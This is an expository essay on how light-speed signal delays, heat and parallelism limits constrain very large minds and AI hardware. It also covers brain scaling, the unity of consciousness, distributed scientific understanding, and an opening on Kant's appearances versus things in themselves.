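Signal delays get worse as a mind grows, unlike the limits on prediction and proof, which apply to minds of every size. A machine as large as the Earth could store far more than a human brain, but a signal would need about 0.04 seconds to cross it. This delay affects what such a mind could understand, because it must bring two ideas together to see how they are connected, and the parts that hold them might be thousands of kilometres apart.

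The argument goes like this:

1. A thought of the whole mind requires its parts to exchange signals.
2. No signal travels faster than light.
3. The time that light takes to cross a mind grows in proportion to the mind's diameter.
4. So the shortest time in which the whole mind can have a thought also grows with its diameter.

The physics behind this delay is very secure. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) mentions wormholes, shortcuts through space, as a way around it, but nobody knows whether they can exist.

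The claim that a thought needs signals from the whole mind is more open to question. A large mind could do much of its thinking in small, fast regions, as human brains do. Its regions might also need to exchange signals less often during a thought if each did more work on its own. The argument therefore limits the speed only of thoughts that involve the whole mind.

### Crossing time and the delay ratio

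The crossing time is the time a signal takes to travel from one side of a mind to the other. Whether a particular crossing time is long depends on how quickly the mind's parts work, so Sandberg divides it by the time of one local processing step. The result is the delay ratio, *S*:

*S* = length / (signal speed × step time)

For the human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step time of one millisecond. A signal therefore takes one step to cross the brain, so *S* is 1. For computer chips in 1999, *S* was only 0.001 to 0.01, so signals crossing the chip caused little delay, though Sandberg noted that the problem was growing.

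*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that logic gates caused most of the delay in a chip until about 2000, after which the wires did. A signal could no longer cross a whole chip within one clock cycle.

We can roughly estimate *S* for an AI chip. Nvidia's H100 is about 3 centimetres across, and its clock ticks about 1.755 billion times a second, or once every 0.57 nanoseconds. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes that signals cross a chip at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal crosses the H100 in about one nanosecond, so *S* is just under 2. That is close to the ratio for the brain, although the crossing time and the step time are both about a million times shorter.

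The ratio depends on what counts as a step. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the researcher Ege Erdil points out that a chip does nothing useful in one tick. An A100, the model before the H100, takes about 30 ticks to read its fastest shared memory and 200 to 350 ticks to read the next level. Even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least about 4.5 microseconds. If one matrix multiplication counts as a step, the ratio falls to about 0.0002.

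The next table gives crossing times for much larger systems. Signals travel at 100 metres per second in the brain and at the speed of light in all the other systems. The shell is a hypothetical sphere of computers around the Sun.

| System | Distance across | Crossing time | Crossings in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 0.001 seconds | 2.5 trillion |
| Large data centre | 1 km | 0.0000033 seconds | 760 trillion |
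| Earth | 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds | 60 billion |
| Jupiter | 140,000 km | 0.5 seconds | 5 billion |
| Shell at the Earth's orbit | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 2.5 million |
| Galaxy | 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | None |

Light travels about three million times as fast as the brain's signals, so a machine could be much larger than a brain and still send signals across itself as quickly. Light would cross a machine 300 kilometres wide in one millisecond. But the machine's parts would probably be much faster than neurons too. If an Earth-sized machine had processors that took a step every nanosecond, each would take 42 million steps before a signal from the far side could reach it.

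### Checking Laughlin's message counts

In Nautilus' *Can a Living Creature Be as Big as a Galaxy?*, the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin argues that no creature with a mind like ours could be much larger than a star, because signals would take too long to cross its brain. He estimates that a signal crosses a human brain in about a millisecond, which allows 2 trillion crossings in a lifetime. That figure is reasonable, since 2 trillion milliseconds is 63 years. He then claims that a brain as large as the solar system would need more than the age of the universe for the same number of crossings.

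Whether this is right depends on where the solar system ends. Neptune's orbit is about 60 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light crosses it in 8.3 hours. Two trillion crossings would take 1.9 billion years, much less than the universe's age of 13.8 billion years. The claim holds only for a brain at least about seven times as wide as Neptune's orbit. It would easily hold if Laughlin included the Oort cloud, a shell of comets that astronomers think lies thousands of times farther from the Sun than the Earth is.

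His figure for the galaxy also looks wrong for the part we can see. He writes that there has been time for only about 10,000 messages to cross it since it formed, but a diameter of 100,000 light years and an age of 13 billion years give 130,000. His figure would require a diameter of 1.3 million light years, which is closer to the size of the galaxy's dark matter halo. This makes little difference to his conclusion, since a signal can cross a human brain 130,000 times in about two minutes.

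However, the number of crossings doesn't measure how much work a mind does between them. Laughlin acknowledges that parallel processing lets the brain do more with each crossing. A mind as large as the solar system could do an enormous amount of parallel processing during each 8.3-hour crossing, so making fewer crossings than a person would not by itself show that it had accomplished less.

### A fixed supply of energy

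The laws of physics limit how far adding processors can make up for slow signals. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from a result in quantum mechanics: to change from one state to a clearly different one in a time Δ*t*, a system needs an average energy of at least πħ/2Δ*t*, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer with total energy *E* can therefore carry out at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second.

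The total number of operations a computer can do per second doesn't depend on how the designer divides its energy among logic gates. If *N* gates share energy *E* equally, each gets *E*/*N* and runs at one *N*th of the speed of a single gate using all of it. Spreading the same energy over a larger volume doesn't add operations either, so a bigger machine computes more only if it also has more energy.

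Lloyd applies this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all its mass as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, so each bit could change about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second, or once every 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Light needs 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the computer's 10 centimetres. Each part could therefore take about 8 billion steps, which Lloyd rounds to 10¹⁰, before a signal arrived from the other side, so the parts would have to work mostly in parallel.

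Nobody knows how to build such a machine, whose memory Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. But a computer made of ordinary matter would have a similar problem. Lloyd estimates that a bit stored on an atom could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, or roughly 300,000 times while light crosses a computer 10 centimetres wide.

Compressing the computer shortens its crossing time without changing the total number of operations. In the extreme case, a one-kilogram black hole, a signal could cross the computer in less time than one step takes. But the computer would lose nearly all its memory, keeping only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Physicists also don't know whether anyone could get the results of a computation out of a black hole.

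### Fisher's bound on parallel work

In *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think* (1988), the mathematician David Fisher worked out a limit on how much parallel processing can help when signals take time to travel. The limit applies to machines of any size, and we can derive a simple version of it.

Suppose that processors fill space, and a signal takes one step to get from each to the next. They have to finish a job in *t* steps and bring the answer together in one place. A processor *r* steps away must send its contribution by time *t* − *r*, so processors more than *t* steps away can't help. The number within reach is about 4*t*³, the volume of a ball of radius *t*. Adding up the steps that each of them can work gives π*t*⁴/3, which is just over *t*⁴.

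A job that takes *T* steps on one processor therefore needs at least about *T*^(1/4) steps on any machine in three-dimensional space. On a flat machine, such as a single layer of circuits, the number of processors within reach grows only as *t*², so the minimum is about *T*^(1/3) steps.

A job of 10²⁴ steps, at one nanosecond per step, would take one processor 32 million years. The bound for three dimensions is (10²⁴)^(1/4) = 10⁶ steps, or one millisecond. To finish that quickly, the machine would need about 4 billion billion processors in a ball with a radius of 300 kilometres. A flat machine would need at least about 10⁸ steps, or a tenth of a second.

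This is still a very large speed-up, but it would be much larger if signals arrived instantly, because doubling the number of processors could then always halve the time. Under Fisher's bound, 16 times as much work takes at least twice as long, however many processors there are. Markov reviews many physical limits on computing and finds most too loose to matter in practice, but considers this one reasonably tight.

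Fisher also shows that the time must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of inputs. Memory takes up space, so if a mind stores eight times as much at the same density, a thought that uses all of it will take at least twice as long.

The calculation assumes that the job divides perfectly into parallel parts. If each of the 10²⁴ steps needed the result of the one before, the job would take 32 million years however many processors the machine had. A small machine would suit such a job best, because intermediate results would travel shorter distances.

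### Why large machines must run cool and slow

Computing produces heat, and a large object has relatively little surface through which to lose it. If a sphere of radius *R* gives off *P* watts per cubic metre, its total heat is *P* × 4π*R*³/3. In empty space it loses heat by radiation, at a rate of σ*T*⁴ per square metre, where *T* is now its temperature in kelvins and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Over the whole surface this comes to σ*T*⁴ × 4π*R*². Setting the two equal gives the largest radius that radiation alone can keep at that temperature:

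*R* = 3σ*T*⁴ / *P*

Sandberg's blog post has several cases calculated at 3,600 kelvins, about the highest temperature that ordinary solid matter can survive. The table adds the corresponding sizes at 300 kelvins, about 27°C.

| Source of heat | Watts per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer processor | 100 million | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
| Proposed quantum-dot logic | 61,787 | 460 m | 2 cm |
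| Human brain tissue | 14,300 | 2 km | 10 cm |
| Planet-sized machine | 4.8 | 6,000 km | 290 m |

A machine the size of a planet would have to produce about 3,000 times less heat per cubic metre than a human brain to avoid melting. It would still use about as much power as 200 billion billion human brains.

Pumping a coolant through the machine helps remove heat, and so do radiators much larger than its surface. But the pipes take up room, so signals have to travel farther. According to the blog post's model, quantum-dot circuits running at full speed could fill less than 1 per cent of a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, because pipes would take up the rest. If the circuits ran at 3 per cent of full speed, they could fill 86 per cent of the sphere.

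Slowing down helps so much because some circuits can avoid most of the heat if they run slowly. Ordinary computers discard information. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs can't be worked out from the output. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that discarding a bit produces at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Today's computers typically produce about 100 million times that. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, so Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to it.

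Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proves that any computer that exchanges heat with its surroundings, even a reversible one, must give some off. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, calculates how the maximum rate of computing grows with a machine's radius, *R*. For ordinary computers it grows as the surface area, or *R*², and for reversible ones as the square root of area times volume, or *R*^2.5. Both rates grow more slowly than volume, so each cubic metre does less computing as the machine gets larger. If a machine becomes 100 times as wide, its volume grows a million times, but an ordinary computer can do only 10,000 times as much and a reversible one 100,000 times as much.

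A reversible machine can still do far more computing in total by being large and slow. In the blog post's example, quantum-dot circuits that run at 3 per cent of full speed give off a thousandth of the heat, so the machine's radius can grow from about 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine does about 30 million times as many operations per second. But its crossing time is a thousand times longer, while each step takes only about 32 times longer, so its delay ratio is also about 32 times higher.

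Sandberg's 1999 paper has an even more extreme example. A shell of computers that used the Sun's energy to erase as many bits per second as possible would have a temperature of about 6 kelvins and a radius of 6.8 × 10¹⁴ metres. A signal travelling at the speed of light would take 52 days to cross it. Sandberg considers the shell far too large to be practical, partly because of these delays.

### Brain size and delay in animals

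Mammal brains range in size from a shrew's to a whale's, so comparing them should show whether larger brains have longer delays. A thicker nerve fibre, or axon, can carry signals faster, but according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. If every axon grew thicker in proportion to the brain, the wiring would also push the brain's working parts farther apart.

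*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most of the axons connecting the two halves of the brain are about as wide in large mammals as in small ones. Large brains add a small number of thick axons, the widest of which measured about 9 micrometres in a human brain and 6.5 in a macaque's. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, a study of mice, adds that this extra thickness does not fully make up for the greater distances in larger brains.

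Other evidence suggests that large brains compensate for their size fairly well. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008) found that the fastest axons cross the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, in 1 to 5 milliseconds. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* found that signals travel between the two halves of the brain in comparable times in rats, monkeys and humans, even though human brains are much wider than rats'. Many brain rhythms also have similar frequencies in large and small brains, which *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* attributes to thicker and better insulated axons.

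These findings are compatible if a few fast fibres deliver the most urgent messages on time while ordinary messages take longer. Both kinds of fibre seem common enough to matter. *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*, a talk by Wang (2004), gives 10 to 200 milliseconds for signals to cross the brain and about 1 millisecond for a nerve impulse. So Sandberg's delay ratio of 1 describes only the fastest human fibres, and for slower ones the ratio could be 100 or more.

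Some evidence also suggests that fast communication within the brain helps people think. Scientific American describes a study of 29 healthy people in which those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain regions had the best working memory. This is a correlation in a small group, and it does not show how much a longer delay would harm a mind with more neurons to compensate.

Evolution could reduce the delays in brains by improving their wiring, because nerve signals travel far slower than light. A machine that already sends signals at nearly the speed of light has almost no room for such improvement, so the modest delays in elephant and whale brains are a poor guide to the delays in a planet-sized mind.

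### Latency in present AI systems

AI systems already have to wait for signals, although these delays, called latency, come mostly from electronics and software rather than from the speed of light. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through the model's layers in order. Erdil considers a model with 100 layers, each needing two sequential matrix multiplications. Each multiplication has to take about 100 microseconds to use an A100 GPU efficiently. The 200 multiplications then take about 20 milliseconds, so the model can write about 50 tokens per second in any one reply.

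The chip can write many replies at once, but this does not make any of them arrive sooner. Erdil concludes that the models of the time were much better than humans at parallel work but did not think faster in any meaningful sense. His claim about speed seems too strong, because by his own estimate such a model wrote about 20 words a second while a fast human typist managed one.

The limit of 50 tokens also comes from wanting to use expensive chips efficiently. If each multiplication took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, all 200 would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens per second. At that rate, the speed of light would begin to matter. If every multiplication had to wait for a signal from the other side of a data centre one kilometre wide, each token would take 0.7 milliseconds longer.

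In a discussion below Erdil's essay, one participant proposed hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the network, which might run a million times faster than a brain. Such a chip would have to grow with the network. Another participant calculated that a chip with 10¹⁵ circuits would cover about 2 square kilometres. A single clock for the whole chip could then tick only about 300,000 times a second, because its signal would have to reach every part. The reply was that engineers would use thousands of smaller chips with their own clocks. That would keep local steps fast, but messages between distant chips would still take many ticks.

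Latency could also limit how large a model people can train. Training adjusts the model after each batch of text, so one batch has to finish before the next can start. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how much training would fit into three months if chips were free and unlimited. Their model has 100 blocks of layers. Each batch goes forward and then backward through all of them, which takes 400 multiplications in a row. If each multiplication takes 9 microseconds, half for the chip and half for the network, one batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

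About 2.2 billion batches fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per batch and 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 400 trillion parameters, no matter how many chips are used. Training it takes roughly 10³¹ arithmetic operations, about 100,000 times as many as the largest training run in 2024.

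Engineers could raise this limit by reducing latency, using larger batches, or building models with fewer, wider layers. A tenfold reduction in latency would allow about 100 times as much computation. With the most optimistic assumptions about batches, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get a limit of 3 × 10³⁶ operations. That would take more energy than the whole world uses in a year, so people would run out of energy before latency became the main constraint. Light can travel 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, so hardware could also improve a good deal before the speed of light becomes the main obstacle.

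Another solution is to communicate less often. *DES-LOC* (2025) presents a method for doing this when training across many machines. The paper models total training time as computing time plus communication time, so skipping an unnecessary message directly shortens training.

### Fewer thoughts with more in each

A machine as large as the Earth could probably still think at a human pace. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds, so he takes that distance as the maximum size of a mind that works at normal human speed. The Earth's diameter is less than half that limit, and Jupiter's is nearly five times the limit.

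However, this allows only one crossing every 100 milliseconds. If a human thought requires 100 exchanges across the whole brain, a machine that thought in the same way could be at most 300 kilometres across. Nobody knows how many exchanges a thought requires, and the number could be very different for a machine.

A compact machine could be much faster than a brain. At the speed of light, a signal crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, three million times faster than Sandberg's figure for the brain. Heat and slow memory would keep a real machine below this limit, but even if it were a thousand times slower, it would exchange signals 3,000 times as fast as a brain.

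By Earley's calculations, a machine that becomes ten times as wide can do about 100 times as many operations per second, or about 300 times as many if it is reversible. A signal also takes ten times as long to cross it, so the machine can do at least 1,000 times as much computing during each crossing. A larger mind would therefore take longer over each thought that involves the whole mind, but it could put much more computing into that thought.

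The best size for a mind depends on what there is to understand. If a new theory requires a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, a compact mind would reach it sooner. If it requires combining a huge number of facts that can be examined separately, a larger mind might do better despite the delay. A shell at the Earth's orbit could combine more facts than any planet-sized machine, but a signal could cross it only about 87 times a day. The shell would probably fail the Effective Altruism Forum's test for a quality superintelligence, which has to be at least as fast as a typical human mind, even if it understood things that no human could.

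## Whether a very large mind could think as one

If an Earth-sized machine did most of its thinking in small regions, the time signals took to cross it would seldom matter. But it would be less clear that the machine was one mind, or that it understood anything its regions did not.

### Three senses of unity

People who call something one mind can mean at least three things:

- It has shared information: what one part learns, the other parts can use in their own reasoning.
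- It has a single stream of decisions: the parts settle on one course of action at a time.
- It has a single experience: everything the parts perceive and feel appears together to one subject.

A mind can have one of these without the others. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In experiments, researchers showed such patients a picture on the left side of their view, which reaches only the right half of the brain. The patients said they had seen nothing, because they spoke with the left half and the two halves no longer shared this information. Yet they could pick out the object by touch with the left hand. In daily life the patients still mostly acted as one person, and Sandberg notes that the conscious mind still experiences itself as unitary after the cut.

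Understanding requires bringing the relevant information together. If one region of a machine stores the length of the month and another stores the motion of the Moon's nodes, the machine can't explain the Saros eclipse cycle until some region has both facts and works out how they are connected. Being able to look up both facts is not enough, since a person can do that without understanding the connection.

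A single stream of decisions seems less important, since two regions of the mind could work on different problems, disagree about what to do next, and still each explain something. Explaining things and answering new questions doesn't obviously require a single experience either, although McGinn would say that a mind with no experience at all could not understand consciousness.

### Fast modules and slow coordination

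Sandberg argues that a mind can cope with delay by working at several speeds. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. People often credit conscious thought with things that the lower levels did several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have more of these levels and stay unified at the top despite its long delays.

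Suppose that an Earth-sized machine consists of spherical modules, each with a radius of 15 kilometres. Light crosses a module in 0.1 milliseconds and the whole machine in 42.5, so a module can complete about 425 internal crossings for each crossing of the whole. Roughly 50 million such modules would fit inside the Earth. Now suppose that a thought requires 100 exchanges of signals, one after another. The time it takes depends on how many of them have to cross the whole machine:

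| Exchanges that cross the whole machine | Time for the thought |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.25 seconds |
| 50 | 2.13 seconds |
| 10 | 0.43 seconds |
| 1 | 0.05 seconds |
| None | 0.01 seconds |

A thought that needs one long-distance exchange is about 80 times as fast as one that needs 100, though that single exchange still takes four-fifths of the time. Designers could also add a level in between, made of regions 600 kilometres across. A signal would cross each region in 2 milliseconds, so each level would be about 20 times slower than the one below it.

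Long connections take up space as well as time. Sandberg describes a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and a surface layer, 1,350 metres thick, of processing nodes 0.3 millimetres across. Each node has about 100 links, and about one in 100 links runs to a distant part of the sphere. These long links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. A mind of the same size with more long links between its parts would have room for fewer parts.

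Each module in the Earth-sized example has the volume of about 10 million billion human brains. If wiring and cooling left only a millionth of that for processors, the processors would still fill the volume of 10 billion brains, and a signal would cross the module in a tenth of the time it takes to cross one brain. A single module could therefore be a superintelligence, and the whole machine would have an advantage only on problems too large for one module.

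### Problems that divide and problems that do not

Some problems need very little communication between modules. Suppose two modules on opposite sides of the Earth each store yes-or-no answers about the same trillion items. To find the total number of yeses, one module only has to send its count, which takes about 40 bits.

Finding out whether any item has a yes on both lists is much harder. In the worst case, any method guaranteed to be right has to send about a trillion bits, as much as one whole list. This result comes from communication complexity, a field of computer science that Andrew Yao founded in 1979. Allowing a small chance of error doesn't help much, because the number of bits still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

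A module could send its whole list in one burst, but other problems require many exchanges in a row. Suppose that each entry on one list gives the position of the next entry to read on the other, and that reaching the answer takes 1,000 such steps. This takes 42.5 seconds if the lists stay in separate modules, but at most 0.1 seconds if both are in the same module.

In both cases the obvious remedy is to copy one list into the module that holds the other. The whole machine has to think as one only if the material is too large for any module and has no adequate summary. The 256 elements that all affect one another in different ways were a small example of such material. Nobody knows how many scientific problems are like that on a planetary scale. Scientists have mostly succeeded with problems they could summarise, but this may be because those were the ones people could solve.

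A large machine could also use copying to find the analogies between distant fields that Wolfram expects bigger brains to notice, such as an idea from relativity that also applies to biological evolution. Among 1,000 fields there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to compare. The machine could copy its knowledge of the relevant fields into one module and compare them there after a delay of a fraction of a second. Finding these analogies would require the machine's broad knowledge but very few thoughts involving the whole machine.

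### Why people think one thing at a time

The human mind processes a great deal in parallel, but its decisions carry very little information per second. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated this rate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, using bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist makes about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

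People process information only a little faster when they don't have to move their fingers. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which is about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second. Rates for other tasks in the survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is only a rough figure.

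Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. The 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, which is about the same rate as a person's entire behaviour.

Part of the gap arises because the senses work in parallel while thought seems serial. The retina sends a million signals to the brain at once. But people who have to do two tasks at the same time delay the second, guests at a party follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider lines of play one at a time. Zheng and Meister find this puzzling, since a player who could examine many lines at once would have a large advantage.

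Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource in the brain. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister objects that nobody has clearly identified the resource, and that the effects psychologists measure are around a factor of two. He suggests the brain may need so many neurons to switch quickly between tasks, as a driver does when glancing from the road to a mirror or the speedometer. Zheng and Meister also consider whether human thought handles one thing at a time because it evolved from the first nervous systems, which probably steered animals towards food and had to choose one direction at a time.

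The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. He accepted the low figure for conscious tasks.

The figure is also a poor measure of how much thinking lies behind an action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 32 legal moves has produced at most five bits, whether the move was a blunder or brilliant. A very large mind could likewise make only one decision an hour and still understand a great deal.

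If serial thought is a relic of how animals move, a designed mind need not have it. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister said that 1,000 parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would narrow the gap, and that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't have them. Until someone explains this, we can't tell from humans whether thought has to be serial or animals just happened to evolve that way.

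### Threads that branch and merge

Wolfram also traces the single thread to the fact that animals can't go in two directions at once. He thinks this is probably why people have one thread of conscious experience, and why they speak and write one word after another. He also considers the single thread part of what makes a system mind-like. A brain not restricted to one small stream of decisions might do more computation, but he doesn't think it would be a mind like ours.

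But Wolfram also describes a "multiway" mind, whose threads of experience branch and merge. Its thoughts would form a graph rather than the single stream people have. He imagines a language model that generates a graph of texts instead of a single text. Adding neurons to a brain wouldn't produce such a mind, which requires a different architecture.

Branching and merging could be useful in chess, for example. A multiway player could follow 1,000 lines of play at once. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the player could merge those lines and analyse the position once. Chess programs already reuse their analysis this way, although that doesn't mean they have several threads of experience.

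A multiway mind might also understand some structures more directly than people do. Wolfram points out that people can follow nested phrases, which form a tree, but struggle with expressions that form a graph with loops, because they would have to track several threads of thought at once. People can still work through such a graph on paper, one path at a time. A concept that depended on seeing all the paths together would probably be aid-bound for them, since they can draw the graph but can't hold it in mind.

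Merging threads is harder in a large machine. Two threads on opposite sides of the Earth can't merge until at least one signal has crossed between them, so they could merge at most about 23 times a second, while threads within one module could merge 10,000 times a second. A planet-sized multiway mind would therefore tend to have many closely connected groups of threads that seldom merged with each other.

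### A chord or an arpeggio

Delay might limit a single experience more strictly. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) considers whether the parts of an experience must be active at the same time, like the notes of a chord, or can come in sequence, like an arpeggio.

Suppose that seeing a red ball roll has three ingredients, for colour, shape and motion, and that a machine activates each in turn for 10 milliseconds. All three occur within 30 milliseconds but never together. According to the view Bennett calls Arpeggio, that is enough for one experience. The opposing view, Chord, requires all the ingredients to be active at one instant, and the places where they occur to exchange signals in both directions within the same short window. Bennett's *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* had already proved that a system can go through all the ingredients without ever having them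 together. If each ingredient stayed active until the end of the window, they would overlap, and the difference between going through them all and having them together would disappear.

Chord limits how large a mind with one experience can be. If the window lasts a time θ and signals travel at speed *v*, a signal can make a round trip within the window only between places up to *v*θ/2 apart. The mind can therefore be at most *v*θ/2 wide if every place has to communicate directly with every other, or *v*θ wide if they all communicate through a hub in the centre. For the human brain, Bennett uses a speed of 10 metres per second and a window of 50 milliseconds, which gives a maximum width of half a metre with a hub. The brain is about 15 centimetres across, so it easily fits.

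At the speed of light the limits are much larger:

| Window | Maximum width with a central hub | Maximum width if all parts communicate directly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 15,000 km | 7,500 km |
| 100 milliseconds | 30,000 km | 15,000 km |
| 500 milliseconds | 150,000 km | 75,000 km |

An Earth-sized mind, 12,700 kilometres across, could therefore have a single experience within 50 milliseconds if it had a hub. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) gives a similar maximum size of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 kilometres for time windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

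A longer window would allow a larger mind. Bennett replies that nobody can choose the window freely, because the ingredients have to last long enough to overlap. Patterns of activity in the human cortex last only about 10 to 100 milliseconds, but a computer's memory can keep its state for years. A shell of computers at the Earth's orbit might meet the size limit if each of its moments lasted at least 17 minutes. So for machines, the limit probably affects the pace of experience more than the size of the mind.

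The evidence for Chord comes mostly from brains. When people consciously see a briefly shown image, distant areas of the cortex synchronise for a moment, although local activity can be just as strong when they miss it. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain causes a strong local response that does not spread. Bennett accepts that neither finding proves Chord. The findings seem to be better evidence that brain areas must exchange signals than that all the ingredients must be active at the same instant.

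Special relativity also poses a problem for Chord in a very large mind. If two distant events are so close in time that light could not travel from one to the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether they happened at the same time. The problem disappears if the ingredients overlap for longer than light takes to cross the mind, because every observer will then find a moment when all the ingredients are active.

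The two views have very different consequences for extended minds. According to Chord, a person with a brain implant could form one mind with a nearby computer if signals made the round trip in about 10 milliseconds. Over a much slower link, the two would take turns, forming what Bennett calls "a bigger committee". A crowd of people in conversation could not have a single experience, because speech is too slow. An AI system in a data centre is easily small enough for signals to cross it in time, but conventional hardware updates only some of its parts at a time, so the system might never have all the ingredients of an experience active together.

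According to Arpeggio, all of these could have a single experience. So could a river or a galaxy over a long enough window, unless the theory adds further conditions. Bennett counts this as a reason to prefer Chord, though someone who already believes that consciousness is everywhere would not see it as a problem. Testing machines is also difficult because, as *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes in applying the two views to AI agents, nobody can directly observe whether an artificial agent experiences a moment.

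### Science as a distributed thinker

If Chord is true and a giant machine is only a committee, it might still understand things that none of its modules did. Science already works somewhat like this. Wolfram describes a society as a collection of threads that language knits together. Scientists share information slowly, through papers and conferences. They have no single stream of decisions, since rival laboratories pursue different ideas, and they presumably don't share a single experience.

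Yet the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson can usually work out together how a change to one part of the detector would affect the result, even if none of them could do so alone. By the definition of understanding used so far, the group understands the discovery. One could object that only individual people understand anything, and that each physicist understands part of the work and trusts colleagues about the rest. But this doesn't explain how the group can answer questions that no member could answer alone.

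This kind of understanding can have gaps that are hard to see. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The proof was spread over hundreds of papers by about 100 authors. One part depended on an unfinished manuscript, so for years many mathematicians relied on an incomplete proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finally published a replacement for that part in 2004, and it ran to more than 1,000 pages.

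### New understanding or a large library

A community can also have all the parts of an explanation without anyone having put them together. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the disease.

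Before 1986, the medical literature contained the findings on both fish oil and Raynaud's disease, but nobody had connected them. A giant machine would be in the same position if one module stored the papers on fish oil, another stored the papers on Raynaud's disease, and nothing brought them together. It could still answer questions about either subject and pass a very long exam. A better test would use questions whose answers depend on a connection nobody has written down, then change one of the facts and check whether the machine revises its explanation correctly.

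Passing that test would show that the machine understood something new, but not that people couldn't learn it. Doctors could follow Swanson's reasoning as soon as he explained it. If every module were a human-like mind, people could in principle learn any explanation that one module could grasp. To understand something that no human could, the machine would need modules that were better than human minds, or an explanation that only many modules together could use. In the second case, the machine would again depend on the slow signals between modules, because no module could answer new questions about the explanation on its own.

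## Whether any mind could know reality as it is in itself

Even if a superintelligence came to understand something no human could, it might still know the world only as it appears to a machine of its kind. Philosophers have asked for centuries whether any mind could know reality as it is in itself. Immanuel Kant's answer, from 1781, is still the usual starting point.

### Kant on appearances and things in themselves

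In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes appearances, which are objects as people experience them in space and time, from things in themselves, which are whatever exists apart from anyone's experience. He argues that space and time belong only to the way people perceive, so they would vanish if there were no perceivers.

One of Kant's main arguments comes from geometry. People seem to know for certain, without measuring anything, that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. He thinks the ideas of "two" and "straight line" don't contain this fact, and experience could never show that it holds without exception. He concludes that people can know it in advance only because space is a form that their minds give to whatever they perceive.

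Kant does not mean that ordinary objects are illusions. He agrees that we can call a rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the real thing behind it, but he adds that the raindrops, and even the space they fall through, are appearances too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* explains, scientists who investigate what the drops are made of will only find more appearances.

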